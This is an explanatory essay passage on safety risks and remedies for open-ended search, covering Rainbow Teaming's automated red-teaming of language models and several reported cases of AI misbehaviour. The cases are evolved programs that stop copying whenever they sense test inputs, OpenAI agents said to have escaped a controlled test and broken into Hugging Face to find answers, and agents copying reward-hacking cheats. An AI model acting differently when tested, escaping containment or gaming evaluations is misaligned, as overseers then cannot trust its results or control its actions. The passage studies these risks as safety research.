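Removing the objective doesn't prevent gaming, because a search can exploit any rule that decides which candidates survive. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts by Lehman, Clune and many other researchers, describes one case. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms, which survived by copying themselves, from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that copied faster than its parent. The organisms sped up anyway, because they evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test. Although Ofria had not given them a goal, his safety check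 created an incentive to pass it.

### Using open-ended search to find weaknesses

Open-ended methods can also make other AI systems safer. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, automates this for language models with a quality-diversity search. Its archive has a cell for each combination of a type of risk and a style of attack. One language model writes variations on earlier attacks, another judges how well they work, and the program keeps the most effective attack in each cell. Developers can then train the target model to resist these attacks. A follow-up method, Ruby Teaming, gives the search a memory of its recent successes.

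A search for the single most effective attack might find many versions of one weakness, and fixing that weakness could leave others open. A search that keeps many kinds of attack is less likely to miss those others. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit, but argue that the same ability to explore makes failures harder to predict.

Rainbow Teaming has a clear objective in every cell, so it is better evidence for keeping a varied archive than for abandoning goals. People also choose the categories, and a weakness outside them has no cell of its own. The archive is also dangerous, since anyone who obtains it before developers fix the weaknesses could use the attacks.

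### Remedies and their cost

Ecoffet and colleagues offer "few confident recommendations", and most of their proposals are experiments for others to run. Sheth and colleagues describe their remedies as research directions, not complete solutions. The main options are to limit what the search can reach, set safety criteria for what it finds, let people choose, and keep testing the system as it changes.

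#### Limits on resources and surroundings

The most familiar precaution is to limit a search's computing time and surroundings. Most of the robot experiments already did this, and a simulated robot can fall over without hurting anyone. But a tight limit on computing time can prevent discoveries. Sheth and colleagues note that FunSearch, a Google DeepMind program that evolves code, needed about a million rounds to find a useful new rule for packing items into bins. A limit of 100,000 rounds would have stopped it too early.

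Limiting the environment may not hinder a search and can even help it. Novelty search did far better in the hard maze with its outer walls in place than without them.

Discoveries made in a simulator may behave differently in the real world. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training POET's walkers in a crude simulator and then testing them in a more detailed one that stands in for reality. Containment can also fail. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Those agents had a goal, but a search that rewards new behaviour could find a way out by accident.

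#### Minimal safety criteria

A minimal criterion could require every candidate to pass a safety test before the search builds on it. Minimal criteria have worked in maze experiments, but those criteria concerned solving the maze, not safety. How much a safety test hinders discovery depends on how wide the forbidden region is, as in the 20-bit trap. Suppose strings with exactly ten ones are unsafe. A search that has reached nine ones can get past them by flipping at least two zeros at once, which takes about 15 tries on average. If all strings with 10 to 14 ones are unsafe, it must flip at least six zeros at once, which takes about 270,000 tries. Without the restriction, the whole search from all zeros to all ones takes at most about 196 tries.

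During those 270,000 tries, the search would also produce and reject roughly 80,000 unsafe strings. Trying an unsafe string of bits is harmless, but a robot can break itself during a test, and someone has to make a dangerous chemical to test it. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a harder challenge, selective discovery, in which a search must find desirable things without trying certain bad ones. In their simplest version, novelty search must find as many ways of moving as possible without ever testing a robot that hits a wall. This rule could hinder the search, because in Lehman and Stanley's mazes the robots that avoided walls came only after many that hit them.

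#### Human selection

People bred thousands of pictures on Picbreeder, which shows that human selection can guide a search. Ecoffet and colleagues also cite a 2014 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, in which adding human choices to novelty search made it more efficient. Neither project tested whether the choices made the products safer. People can judge a picture at a glance, but a harmful computer program or molecule may look harmless.

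Human attention is also scarce. One run of the maze experiment allowed 250,000 attempts, and reviewing each for ten seconds would take a person almost 700 hours. Reviewing only a sample saves time but lets the search build on results that nobody has examined. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to make the choices instead. That would be much faster, but the search could then exploit the model's mistakes.

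#### Repeated evaluation

Regular testing is the natural response when a safety check goes out of date. It slows the search, which must wait for the results or risk building on something unsafe. It also works only while the tests are hard to cheat. The US standards agency NIST warns that cheating on benchmarks may become a greater threat to evaluations if more capable models are also better at finding new ways to cheat.

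Catching a bad find may not be enough if it stays in the archive. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that could see one another's submissions. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

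These agents had tasks to complete, so the results concern shared records more than the absence of a goal. But open-ended search depends on an archive, which is also a shared record. Deleting unsafe discoveries from the archive would protect agents that have not yet seen them, but it could also remove stepping stones to something valuable.
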